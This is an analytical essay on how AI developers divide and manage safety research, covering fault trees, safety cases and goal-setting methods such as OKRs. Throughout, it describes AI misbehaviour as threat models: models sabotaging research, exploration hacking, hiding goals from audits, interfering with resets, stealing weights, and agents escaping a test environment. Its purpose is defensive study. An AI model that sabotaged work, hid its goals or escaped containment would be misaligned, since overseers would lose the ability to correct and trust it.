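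Whether risk still falls depends on how strongly the developer responds. Suppose research halves the hazard from a model of any given capability. If the developer doesn't change its plans, the hazard halves. If it instead releases a model that would have been one and a half times as dangerous without the research, the hazard falls by only a quarter. If that model would have been more than twice as dangerous, the hazard ends up higher than before the research. In Gan's notation, research that multiplies the hazard by e^(−S) lowers risk only if the developer's response multiplies it by less than e^S.

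A developer is most likely to cancel out the whole gain from safety research when only a safety requirement is delaying its releases. If it releases each model as soon as the risk falls to a level it considers acceptable, better research lets it release sooner at about the same risk. There is some evidence that safety work delays releases. Gan reports that Anthropic, in its filing, describes postponing some releases and initially restricting access to new models to give its safeguards time to catch up. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was also meant to last until more safeguards were ready.

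These cases show that safety research can help developers move faster, but they don't show how much of the benefit developers use for speed rather than for lowering risk. Safety research also can't speed up a developer that is held back by something else, such as a shortage of chips. And if a competitor would have released an unprotected model anyway, releasing a protected one earlier may do little harm.

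### When safety work advances capability

Some safety research speeds up capability research even if nobody diverts compute. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017, partly to get AI systems to pursue goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into the industry. The technique also made chatbots less likely to give harmful answers, so its net effect on risk is hard to judge.

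Gan tests a version of this by assuming that each unit of safety compute also advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. With safety at 14.5% of compute, capability research then runs about 2% faster than at the original split. Under these assumptions, the extra safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58.7%, only slightly less than the drop to 58.1% without the side effect.

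Gan found that knowing whether safety work also advances capability was worth more to the regulator than knowing how productive the work is. If it does advance capability, customers get better models sooner, so the regulator could have taken more compute from them for the same overall cost. A regulator who knew this in advance could have lowered the risk by about another five percentage points.

The extra research raises risk overall only if the learning time lost as capability arrives sooner outweighs the knowledge gained. This is more likely when safety research adds little knowledge and advances capability a lot. In one of Gan's least favourable cases, safety research is weak, advances capability, and produces results that lose some of their value for stronger models. The extra compute still helps, but it lowers the probability only from 98.6% to 98.1%. Gan also assumed the figure of a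 fifth, which surely differs between projects. A developer learns little about building stronger models from a better way to recognise questions about nerve agents, but might learn a lot from a better way to train a strong model under a weak supervisor.

### When results go unused

Research can also fail to lower risk because developers don't apply it. If a method removes a fraction r of the risk from the systems it runs on, and those systems account for a fraction c of the total risk, it removes r × c of the total. For example, a monitor that stops 90% of sabotage but runs only on systems responsible for half of the risk removes 45% of the total. Extending it to the remaining systems would reduce risk more than any improvement in accuracy, and might need no new research.

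Chan and colleagues argue that companies may fail to provide oversight they are capable of, because of its cost or through negligence. They add that when automation frees researchers' time, the researchers could spend it on oversight or on advancing capabilities. Protection can also go unused after a company has paid for it, as when Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked its weapons classifiers.

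Anthropic's newer figures describe a safety tool in wide use. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform, and that all of their actions pass through a monitor before they take effect. That month the company analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions, and the monitor blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 21,000. A second system checks transcripts afterwards and passes about 50 a week to people.

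To work out how much risk the monitor removes, Anthropic would need to know how many of the 21,000 blocked actions would have done harm and how many harmful actions got through. It could estimate the first number by reading a random sample of the blocked actions, and the second by staging sabotage. It would also need to count the agents on its other platforms, where a gap in coverage could matter more than anything the monitor catches.

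## How can a large safety goal be divided into parts?

"Make an AI catastrophe less likely" is too large a goal for any one research project. People have to divide it into smaller problems, such as blocking one type of attack, and later work out what the solutions add up to. Engineers call this decomposition, and they have practised it for decades on missiles, reactors and aircraft. AI developers have borrowed two of their methods, fault trees and safety cases. (Assigning the parts to teams is a separate problem.)

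### Fault trees

H. A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962 to study how the Minuteman nuclear missile's launch system could fail. The analyst writes the event to be avoided at the top and its possible direct causes underneath. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until reaching failures whose rates can be measured or estimated.

"Gates" connect the levels. Under an AND gate, the event happens only if every cause below it happens. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. If the causes are independent, the probabilities combine as follows:

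AND: p₁ × p₂ × p₃

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

When the probabilities are small, the OR result is close to their sum.

A chatbot might have three safeguards against giving detailed weapons advice to someone who asks for it: the model's training to refuse, a classifier that reads the question and a classifier that reads the answer. All three must fail for the advice to get through (an AND gate), so if each fails 10% of the time and they fail independently, this happens 0.1% of the time. But perhaps 1% of conversations take place on a platform without classifiers, as Anthropic's contractor chats did. Only the model's training protects those, and it fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.2%, with about half the failures coming from the 1% of conversations without classifiers.

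Nuclear engineers pair fault trees with event trees, which run forward from an initial fault to its possible consequences. Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models, which multiply the chances of successive steps, are similar to event trees.

### When safeguards share a weakness

Multiplying the three 10% failure rates together is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Anthropic trained its two original classifiers on examples generated from the same list of topics, so both might miss a topic that wasn't on it. The model's own training might have the same gap.

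Suppose a shared weakness defeats all three safeguards in 2% of attacks. Each one still fails 10% of the time overall, so separate tests would give the same results as before. In the remaining 98% of attacks, each fails independently about 8.2% of the time. The chance that all three fail is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

or about 2%, roughly twenty times higher than with full independence. The shared weakness also changes which improvements are worth making:

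| Change | Chance that an attack gets past every safeguard |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05% |
| Halve one safeguard's separate failures | 2.03% |
| Add a fourth safeguard that also fails 10% of the time and has the same weakness | 2.00% |
| Halve the shared weakness | 1.05% |
| Add a fourth safeguard that fails half the time, but independently of the others | 1.03% |

Halving one safeguard's failure rate barely changes the total failure rate here, although it would halve the total if all the failures were independent. The last safeguard in the table does badly in its own tests, so a team that chose projects by test score would probably reject it, but it lowers the total as much as halving the shared weakness would.

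Testers can look for a shared weakness by attacking all the safeguards together. In 1,000 attacks, they would expect about one to get past all of them if the safeguards fail independently, and about 21 if they share the weakness. This test works only if some of the attacks exploit that weakness.

Engineers have learned to take such weaknesses seriously. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which were meant to back one another up. In a software experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, on a million test cases each. They reported in 1986 that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

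AI-written software has the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, protect and test software, reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from AI coding agents. The agents used 23 models, but the programs had substantial failures in common. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A developer that has one model check another's work may therefore get less protection than it expects.

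### Choosing research that fails differently

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether the main alignment techniques have weaknesses in common. In its extreme example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together.

They compared seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three techniques that fit easily into current training had five of these conditions in common: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weak model supervise a strong one. All three could fail if

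- capabilities advance very far or very suddenly
- the model learns to deceive early in its training
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave generally
- judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it
- the model applies what it learned in training to new situations in a dangerous way.

Two other techniques look more complementary. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. The only condition that Dung and Mai clearly list as a problem for both is dangerous generalisation to new situations, so they recommend research on combining the two. More generally, they would often prioritise a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest, even if it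 fails more often.

The techniques with the fewest weaknesses reduce capability the most. One is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable for the foreseeable future, which would discourage companies from using them. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them.

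Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning, not experiment, and they call their analysis exploratory. It isn't entirely consistent, because their table lists iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, while their text says it may be prone to both. They also identify possible shared weaknesses without estimating their size. Two techniques that both work poorly on deceptive models might still fail on different occasions, and only joint tests would show how often they fail together.

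### Safety cases

A safety case starts from the claim that a system is acceptably safe and works back to the evidence, much as a fault tree works back from a harm to its causes. British regulators developed safety cases in the nuclear industry after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, and extended them to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Engineers working on safety-critical software later developed a notation for safety cases called claims, arguments, evidence.

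A claim is a statement about the system, and evidence might be a test result, a proof or an expert survey. An argument explains why the evidence, or smaller claims, are enough to support a claim. The writer may divide a claim into parts or replace it with one that is easier to support. Either step needs a "side-claim" that nothing important has been lost. The writer also lists "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine the case, and explains what has been done about them.

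A case is fragile if it depends on several claims all being true. If it rests on four independent claims, three of them 95% likely and one 50% likely, the chance that all four hold is 43%. Raising the weak claim to 75% would increase that to 64%, whereas making one of the strong claims certain would increase it only to 45%. Research effort should therefore usually go to the weakest claim, if it can be improved. If a case instead rests on separate arguments that would each be sufficient alone, it fails only if all of them fail, so their independence matters most.

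*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and that safety cases are one way to do so. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI researchers have mostly presented safety cases as a justification for releasing a finished system, whereas engineers in older industries maintain them throughout a system's life and use them to find and reduce hazards. If a developer starts its safety case after training, the case can do little to guide the research done beforehand.

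### Bowman's checklist

A plain list is the simplest way to divide a goal. In *The Checklist* (2024), Samuel Bowman gave his best guess at the major goals that Anthropic or a similar developer would have to achieve for the development of broadly superhuman AI to go well. He grouped them into three stages: preparation, getting AI systems to do much of the remaining safety work, and life after AI has transformed society. Preparation includes keeping up in capabilities, aligning the first transformative systems, and adding safeguards that would work even if those systems tried to cause harm. Bowman leads a safety research group at Anthropic, and he notes that his job biased the list towards technical research and catastrophic risks.

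A list like this can show a developer what it has neglected, but not how much each item reduces risk. Some items also depend heavily on others. For example, if the first transformative systems are subtly misaligned, the developer can't rely on the safety research they do. Aligning those systems is itself a very large goal. Anthropic's alignment researchers have written that they are unlikely to know in time whether an alignment process that seems to have worked really has.

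### A safety case for debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) divided one such goal much further in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagined a company that internally uses an AI system somewhat better than people at AI research. Developers send the system a question in an offline data centre, where it works for perhaps 12 hours and produces a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is that the system sabotages research, for example by faking results.

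To prevent this, the company trains the system through debates. Two AI debaters argue about an answer, a model that simulates human judgement picks the winner, and training rewards it. The hope is that honesty becomes the best strategy. The safety case depends on four claims, all of which have to hold:

| Claim | What could undermine it | Research needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can | The system avoids trying strategies it doesn't want training to reinforce | Ways to detect this "exploration hacking", and model organisms that do it |
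| A system that debates this well is mostly right | Some false arguments are too hard to refute, or judges have systematic biases | Better debate rules, and experiments with human judges |
| Mistakes stay rare in use | The system meets new situations and developers retrain it too seldom | Methods for settings where retraining would come too late |
| A few mistakes can't cause an unacceptable outcome | The system learns to do more harm with fewer bad actions | Threat modelling, and work on whether honest answers lead to safe actions |

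Substitution is useful for the claim that the system is mostly right, because the system may know more than people do, so they can't check its answers directly. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine an exhaustive debate in which a judge considers every branch of argument and counterargument. Such a debate would be too long to run, but researchers could try to prove that a real debate gives nearly the same answers, and separately investigate whether the exhaustive debate's answers would be right. They could partly test the judges on mathematics problems with known answers, though judges who do well there may do worse on questions nobody can verify.

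Buhl and colleagues argue that a few mistakes are tolerable by estimating how many bad actions sabotage would require and how many the system is likely to take in one run. For example, suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If the bad actions occur independently, about one run in nine million would contain ten or more. If 1% of actions are bad, more than half of runs would.

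This is the same multiplication as before, and a shared cause can invalidate it in the same way. At a rate of 0.1%, a hundred runs would contain about 100 bad actions, and a system that misbehaved deliberately could take most of them in a single run. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop bad actions from accumulating across runs, but it doesn't stop the system from taking many in one run. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that the system might interfere with the reset.

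Buhl and colleagues left some of the evidence in their sketch blank. They call it "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to successful training, and they don't yet know how to rule it out. Experiments with debate have had mixed results. Debate has helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this benefit hasn't carried over to settings where the debaters had little or no such advantage. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. Still, the sketch divided the goal of making the system honest into questions that different researchers could investigate, and it became the basis for the alignment part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda.

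### What happened with a real model

Anthropic tried to divide up the risk of sabotage by an actual model, Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes an earlier plan to make three largely independent arguments: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it wouldn't be inclined to, and that people would catch it if it tried. This division is attractive because the conclusion would fail only if all three arguments were wrong.

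None of the three was strong enough. The model was capable enough to do a fair amount of harm if it wasn't monitored. Bowman was fairly convinced that it had no lasting hidden intentions, but he couldn't rule out that something in a conversation might, on rare occasions, push it out of its normal character. The monitoring infrastructure was incomplete.

The team instead described nine pathways to catastrophe, such as the model tampering with safety experiments or stealing its own weights. It collected a few dozen smaller claims about the model and its safeguards, then wrote a separate argument for each pathway using the claims that applied. The team talked to hundreds of people to find out who would notice strange behaviour and how quickly they would respond. The process took about six months.

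It also revealed work that nobody had planned. A problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, affected two or three of the pathways. This is a small, real example of a shared cause, and the team found it only by following each pathway in detail. An interpretability method that had been a low priority could have made part of the case much stronger. Bowman worked on the report, so he isn't a neutral judge of its value, but a general list of goals would probably have missed these specific findings.

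### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Safety cases usually cover a system that a company wants to release, but a model can also cause harm during training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

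OpenAI's proposal divides protection during training into alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, use models to search for weaknesses in the isolated environments that contain them, and keep tamper-proof records of the models' actions. A monitoring system would alert staff and could pause a run before it did harm. The proposal doesn't cover the use of models after this training.

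Several other parts deal with errors in the safety case itself. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team would look for gaps and write a dissent, and that each senior reviewer could veto the run. If someone found a new flaw that might invalidate the case, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause the affected runs. This is closer to the older industries' practice of maintaining a safety case than to writing one just before release.

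In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out. But he doubted that even all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, and he worried that it relied on listing risks.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and arranged for outside groups to examine some of the claims. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The evidence for these four claims overlaps. If a model can hide its reasoning, a lack of observed attempts is much weaker evidence that it made none. The claim about detection therefore deserves particular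 attention, because some of the others partly depend on it.

### Conditions for a sound division

To put the parts back together, researchers need to cover the whole risk, know how the parts depend on one another, and have a way to test each part, all of which AI makes harder.

A tree can't include a failure that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, which the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. That works for failures a company can survive and notice. Developers could also add a branch for "anything else" and estimate its size from past incidents. If three of the last ten incidents had matched no existing branch, developers would have good reason to distrust a total based only on the known branches.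 However, ten minor incidents would provide little evidence about the risk of an unprecedented disaster.

Dependence is harder to estimate because a capable model can itself be the shared cause of several failures. Unlike a faulty valve, a model trying to escape might look for weaknesses in both its container and its monitor. A model that recognises tests could make several kinds of behavioural evidence misleading at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environments and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a good way to find weaknesses that several barriers share, provided the models try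 as hard as they can.

Even a part that researchers have tested can change when the model improves. In the debate example, sabotage took ten bad actions. If a more capable system needed only two, about one run in four would contain enough of them, even at the same 0.1% error rate. Developers therefore have to rebuild much of the case for each new model, and six months is too long when new models arrive every few months. Bowman expects later reports to take less time because they can reuse earlier work.

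The best reply to these objections is that an incomplete tree can still show which assumptions matter. Nuclear safety provides some evidence for this. In 1975, a team led by Norman Rasmussen used fault trees and event trees to estimate the risk from American reactors. A review panel later concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers. But the team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had most concerned regulators. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault and became serious when a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening.

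AI developers can use a tree in the same way, to find a file permissions problem or decide which claim to investigate next. A tree would be a poor basis for telling a regulator that the total risk is one in a million, because one missing branch could carry more risk than all the others combined.

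## Can company goals be passed down to research teams?

After a developer has divided a safety goal into parts, several teams usually share the work, each with its own manager and other work to finish. Companies often handle this with a goal cascade. Leaders set a goal for the company, each department works out what it must contribute, and each team does the same for its department. The best-known methods are management by objectives, OKRs and hoshin kanri. All three come from ordinary business, where managers can usually tell within a year or so whether staff have reached a goal.

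### Three methods

The management writer Peter Drucker proposed management by objectives (MBO) in 1954. *Objectives and Key Results in Software Teams* (Butler, Zimmermann and Bird, 2023) describes it as a more humane alternative to the style of Frederick Taylor and Henry Ford, who treated workers more like machines. According to the OpenStax textbook chapter *Management by Objectives*, a manager and an employee first agree on the employee's goals. The employee then plans how to reach them, tracks progress and proposes corrections. The manager uses the same goals to assess the employee's contribution.

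In practice, executives often set goals without involving the people who would do the work, and then forgot about the goals. Andy Grove changed this at the chip maker Intel. Each objective came with measurable "key results", everyone could see them, and staff reviewed them every quarter. For example, an objective might be to draw more people to a conference, and its key result might be to raise attendance from 300 to 500. John Doerr learned the system at Intel, named it OKRs (objectives and key results) and later took it to Google.

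Google's *Set goals with OKRs* recommends three to five objectives with about three key results each. Staff grade each key result from 0 to 1, so a team that planned six new features and launched three would get 0.5. Many objectives are "stretch goals", which lie just beyond what seems possible. Google expects an average grade of 0.6 to 0.7 and treats consistent full marks as a sign that the goals are too easy. It also has "committed" objectives, which staff must meet completely or almost completely, according to Shortform, a site that summarises books.

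Tunguz, a former Google employee, describes how each level of management in turn broke down the company's goals until they reached individuals. Google itself recommends a looser approach that combines goals from above with suggestions from below, and it doesn't expect every team to work on every company goal.

Hoshin kanri, which means roughly "managing the direction", is a method for passing company goals down to teams. The Shingo Institute's *Hoshin Kanri* (2016) traces the term to the Japanese tyre maker Bridgestone in 1965. Executives pick three to five goals they consider vital, often for the next three to five years. They tell the managers below them what to achieve but mostly let them work out how, and the methods chosen at each level become the goals of the level below. Middle managers plan one to three years ahead, and teams plan up to a year ahead. At each step, the two levels negotiate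 goals, resources and measures, which practitioners call catchball because ideas go back and forth. In an example from the Darden School of Business, a company wants to improve its operations by 45% in five years, and asks for 20 percentage points from manufacturing, 15 from engineering and 10 from distribution.

Managers put the plan on a single page, the X-matrix, with a list on each side of a large X. Long-term goals go at the bottom, nearer-term goals on the left, priorities that get resources at the top, and measurable results on the right, next to the people responsible. In the corners, managers mark how strongly each item supports the items on the neighbouring list. They can then look for missing marks to find goals that nobody is working on and projects that probably shouldn't be in the plan.

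| | Who sets the goals | How often | What a miss means |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBO | Manager and employee together | Usually once a year | It counts in the employee's assessment |
| OKRs | Leaders set company goals, and teams propose many of their own | Every quarter and every year at Google | On a stretch goal, 0.7 is a good result, and a lower grade helps to set the next goals |
| Hoshin kanri | Executives set the few top goals, and each level below negotiates its own | Every few years, with yearly goals and regular reviews | People look for the cause and revise the plan |

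A developer that uses OKRs for safety work has to be careful with partial grades. If a team puts weapons classifiers on seven of a company's ten platforms, it earns 0.7, but attackers can use the other three. That goal should be a committed one, meaning that the team is expected to achieve it in full. A grade of 0.7 makes more sense for an attempt to invent a better classifier, where partial success is still useful.

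### Do the methods work?

The most impressive figures are for management by objectives (MBO). In 1991 Robert Rodgers and John Hunter pooled 70 cases in which organisations had introduced it. OpenStax reports that productivity rose in 68 of them and fell in two, with an average gain of more than 40%. Butler and colleagues put the gain at 56% where top managers were strongly committed to the method.

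An earlier review, *Studies in MBO Effectiveness* (Kondrasuk, 1981), gives good reason to doubt those numbers. It examined 185 studies and found that better-designed studies supported MBO less. The five well-controlled experiments leaned towards no effect. Kondrasuk concluded that whether MBO works depends on the circumstances. OpenStax adds that it tends to work better in private companies, in departments without direct contact with customers, and over periods of less than two years.

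Weak study designs could make the gains from MBO look larger than they are. A company that adopts MBO may also buy new machines or replace a bad manager. If output rises by 30% and would have risen by 25% anyway, MBO would appear to raise output by 30% in a before-and-after comparison, but by only about 4% in a comparison with a similar company that had not adopted it. The same problem affects the finding about commitment, since executives who take MBO seriously may run the company better in other ways too.

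Clear goals may matter more than the rest of the method. HRpepper's *Participation does (not) harm*, a short summary on a human resources website, describes a 1985 analysis of eleven ways to raise productivity. Goal-setting and training had the strongest links with productivity, and management by objectives (MBO) had the weakest. A second analysis, from 1986, found no direct benefit from letting employees help set their goals. But leaders can still learn from negotiating goals with staff. At Anthropic, for example, a round of this negotiation, known as catchball, might have revealed sooner that staff understood "ASL-3 security" in two different ways.

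The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham have done the best-known work on goals. Across hundreds of experiments, people with specific, difficult goals did better than people who were told to do their best, as long as they were committed to the goal, able to reach it and free of conflicting goals. On complex tasks, however, a performance goal can get in the way of learning how to do the job, as it did in a simulation of air traffic control. Locke and Latham therefore recommend "learning goals" for such tasks. A trainee controller might aim to find three ways of spacing out aircraft instead of aiming to land 40 of them.

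*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) replies that managers may not know when a task is complex enough to need a learning goal, or how difficult to make the goal. *Goal Setting in Teams* predicts that specific learning goals won't bring teams the benefits they bring individuals. Safety research is complex and mostly done in teams, so it falls largely outside the conditions where the evidence for specific goals is strongest.

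Ordóñez and colleagues' main complaint is that researchers have neglected the harm that goals do. They describe several experiments:

- Students proofread a paragraph that contained errors of grammar and of content. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those with a goal for one kind.
- People choosing shares had goals for both quantity and quality. When both goals were hard, they sacrificed quality.
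- People with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to misreport their results, especially when they had just missed it.

They also discuss the Ford Pinto. Ford's leaders wanted the car to weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and go on sale in 1970. To meet the deadline, managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had done, and the fuel tank could catch fire in a collision.

The Pinto case is weak evidence about goals in general, because Ordóñez and colleagues picked it for its outcome and many companies set tight targets without similar results. Their experiments are better evidence, though the tasks were short and artificial. Locke and Latham published a rebuttal in 2009, but Ordóñez and colleagues stood by their view in *Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*. They compared goals to a strong medicine that is useful in the right dose but needs monitoring.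 The two sides disagree mainly about how common and serious the side effects are. Neither denies that a goal directs attention, which matters for a safety team because it should not overlook everything outside its target.

Research on OKRs is newer and less able to show cause and effect. Butler and colleagues began their study when a vice president at Microsoft asked why decisions at the top took so long to change the code. They interviewed 47 people and sent a survey to about 4,000 engineers and program managers, of whom 512 replied. They found that setting and measuring goals was hard work whatever tools people used. Middle managers seemed crucial for turning broad goals into tasks, and engineers' attitudes also mattered.

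These findings are plausible and come from people who know the work, but staff rated their own teams, and seven in eight people sent the survey didn't answer. The researchers also looked for what goes along with good use of OKRs and didn't test whether teams with OKRs build better software than teams without them. All three researchers worked for Microsoft, which was selling OKR software at the time.

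*Objectives and Key Results in Large-Scale Agile Organizations* (Barbala, Moe and colleagues, 2025) studied OKRs in financial technology. Employees had trouble setting goals and fitting OKRs to their tasks, but training and small weekly promises called "Monday Commitments" helped. Google reports that OKRs improved sales and individual performance among 20,000 employees of the retailer Sears, but doesn't explain how Sears measured this. Ordóñez and colleagues use Sears as a warning. In the early 1990s, it gave its car repair staff a quota of $147 an hour, and they charged customers for unnecessary repairs.

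The case for hoshin kanri comes mostly from people who teach it. The Shingo Institute names Xerox, Hewlett-Packard and a Nissan plant in South Africa as successes but gives no results. Darden's teaching note claims, also without data, that small groups often achieve a 50% improvement just by agreeing on what their standard process should be. Womack (2018), who helped make Japanese production methods famous, writes in *The Cascade of Hoshin* that the many attempts at hoshin planning he has watched "rarely succeed". He says that by the time a goal reaches the front line, managers are too busy with daily problems to do much about it. This is one man's impression, and the institute that published it sells courses on how to do hoshin planning properly.

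None of these studies compared research teams that used one of the methods with similar teams that didn't. An AI developer that adopts one of these methods for its safety researchers is therefore mostly extrapolating from evidence about salespeople, factory workers and software engineers.

### A cascade that reaches the teams

Companies should be able to pass some safety goals down to research teams. In an example with invented numbers, a company starts with the goal "resist attempts to extract weapons advice". Its leaders make this more exact by setting a target that, within two years, skilled testers should need at least 200 hours to get detailed weapons advice from any of the company's systems.

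| Department | Goal for the year | One team's target for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards research | The classifiers withstand 200 hours of expert attack in a test system | An automated attacker finds no universal jailbreak in 48 hours, using questions the team has never seen, and the classifiers block at most 0.1% of harmless requests |
| Product engineering | The classifiers run everywhere that people can talk to the models | A program sends a forbidden test request through every platform each day, and the classifiers stop all of them |
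| Threat response | No known jailbreak works for more than a week | Staff fix at least 18 of the next 20 reported jailbreaks within seven days |

Each team can find out whether it has met its target, and mostly knows what to do if it hasn't. The limit on blocking harmless requests keeps the first team from reaching its target by blocking everything. The daily test request is dull and takes little effort, but it could have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms within a day instead of eleven months.

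Negotiation would improve the plan. The product engineers might answer that a partner company can't install the classifiers before autumn. Leaders could then move the date, lend the partner some engineers or withhold the strongest model from it. Anthropic's public goal put pressure on the company to resolve similar conflicts over its real classifiers, and a cascade can do the same inside a company by giving each department its share of the goal in writing.

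The company can also test whether the teams' targets add up to its goal by hiring people to attack the live systems and measuring how long they take. If every team has met its target and the testers still get through in 20 hours, the plan is missing something, and the successful attacks will help show what.

### A cascade that breaks

The next illustration starts from "models have no hidden harmful goals". On paper it looks just as tidy.

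| Department | Goal for the year | One team's target for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Detect hidden goals before release | An auditing agent finds 80% of the flaws planted in a set of test models and raises false alarms on at most 5% of healthy ones |
| Interpretability | Read a model's intentions from its internal activity | A tool detects 90% of the cases in which researchers have trained a model to conceal its reasons |
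| Training | Give models no reason to acquire harmful goals | Staff remove every training task known to reward cheating |

The teams could meet all of these targets without anyone knowing whether the company had met its goal. *Google's OKR Playbook*, from What Matters, states that it should be obvious to a rational observer whether a team has achieved an objective. Most of the team targets here meet that standard, but the company goal does not. Hiring testers wouldn't tell leaders whether the company has met its goal either, because an audit that finds no problems doesn't prove there are none.

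The cascade breaks in the step from the team's result to the department's goal. Even if the auditing agent reaches 80%, its verdict on a new model is only reliable if

- real hidden goals are similar enough to planted ones for the agent to find them
- the agent works as well on the new model as on the test models
- the new model doesn't recognise the audit and hide its goals
- retraining removes the problems that auditors find, instead of teaching the model to conceal them.

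If each of these four links is 70% likely to hold and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.2401

or about 24%. A manager who hears that every step will probably work could easily expect the plan to work too, when it is about three times as likely to fail.

| Chance that each link holds | Chance that all four hold |
|---|---|
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 41% |
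| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |

Making one of the 70% links certain raises the chance that all four hold to only 34%. If the company instead had a second, independent way to secure each link, also 70% likely to work, each link would hold 91% of the time and all four would hold 69% of the time. The links may not be independent of each other, though. If they always held or failed together, the chance that all four hold would be 70% even without the second methods. Some correlation seems likely, because a model that is good at recognising audits might also be good at hiding its goals from retraining.

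The same arithmetic applies to ordinary schedules. Google tells teams that depend on another team's stretch goals to expect about 70% of them to be delivered. A project that needs four such goals, all from different teams, has about a 24% chance of getting them all on time. Some steps in the weapons cascade are also unreliable, but its teams can measure most of them and repair the ones that fail. In AI safety research, the 70% is only a guess, and nobody has the data to improve it.

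At the quarterly review, a manager who sees 80% will probably ask for 90%. That request would not strengthen any of the four links, although it would be reasonable in a factory. It might even make the measure worse. In AuditBench, flaws that models had learned from documents were much easier to find than those learned from conversations. A team under pressure could raise its average by adding more models with flaws learned from documents to its test set, without making the agent any better at finding flaws.

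Another temptation is to replace the result with a procedure, such as auditing every model before release. Much of Anthropic's retired alignment goal consisted of procedures, presumably because staff can always complete them. Google warns against key results that describe activities, but they are hard to avoid. Its own example of a better key result, publishing customer satisfaction figures by 7 March, is still an output that can be achieved without making customers any happier.

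In catchball, an honest auditing team would say that it doesn't know which results would be enough. Leaders need to hear this because it means the company can't yet promise the goal to anyone. If they treat the answer as a lack of ambition, the team will give them a number without knowing whether it would be enough.

### Where a cascade is useful

There is little direct evidence about how AI developers use these methods for safety research. Google sets OKRs for the whole company, but its guide doesn't cover safety research. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap looks somewhat like the top of a hoshin plan, with a few dated goals and regular reports, but it doesn't list the team goals beneath them. OpenAI's announcement of Superalignment and Google DeepMind's research agenda also describe the companies' aims, but not how managers would divide them between teams using MBO, OKRs or hoshin kanri.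 The closest thing to evidence of a cascade is Karnofsky's account of how a public goal got several of Anthropic's departments to cooperate on jailbreaks.

Toyota treated its research differently from its production. According to Womack, its leaders expected self-driving, electric and shared vehicles to upend the car industry, but couldn't know which technologies would succeed. They ran many experiments side by side, including solid-state batteries, hydrogen cars and partnerships with ride-hailing firms, and accepted that many might fail. They paid for the experiments by passing a cost target down to the factories.

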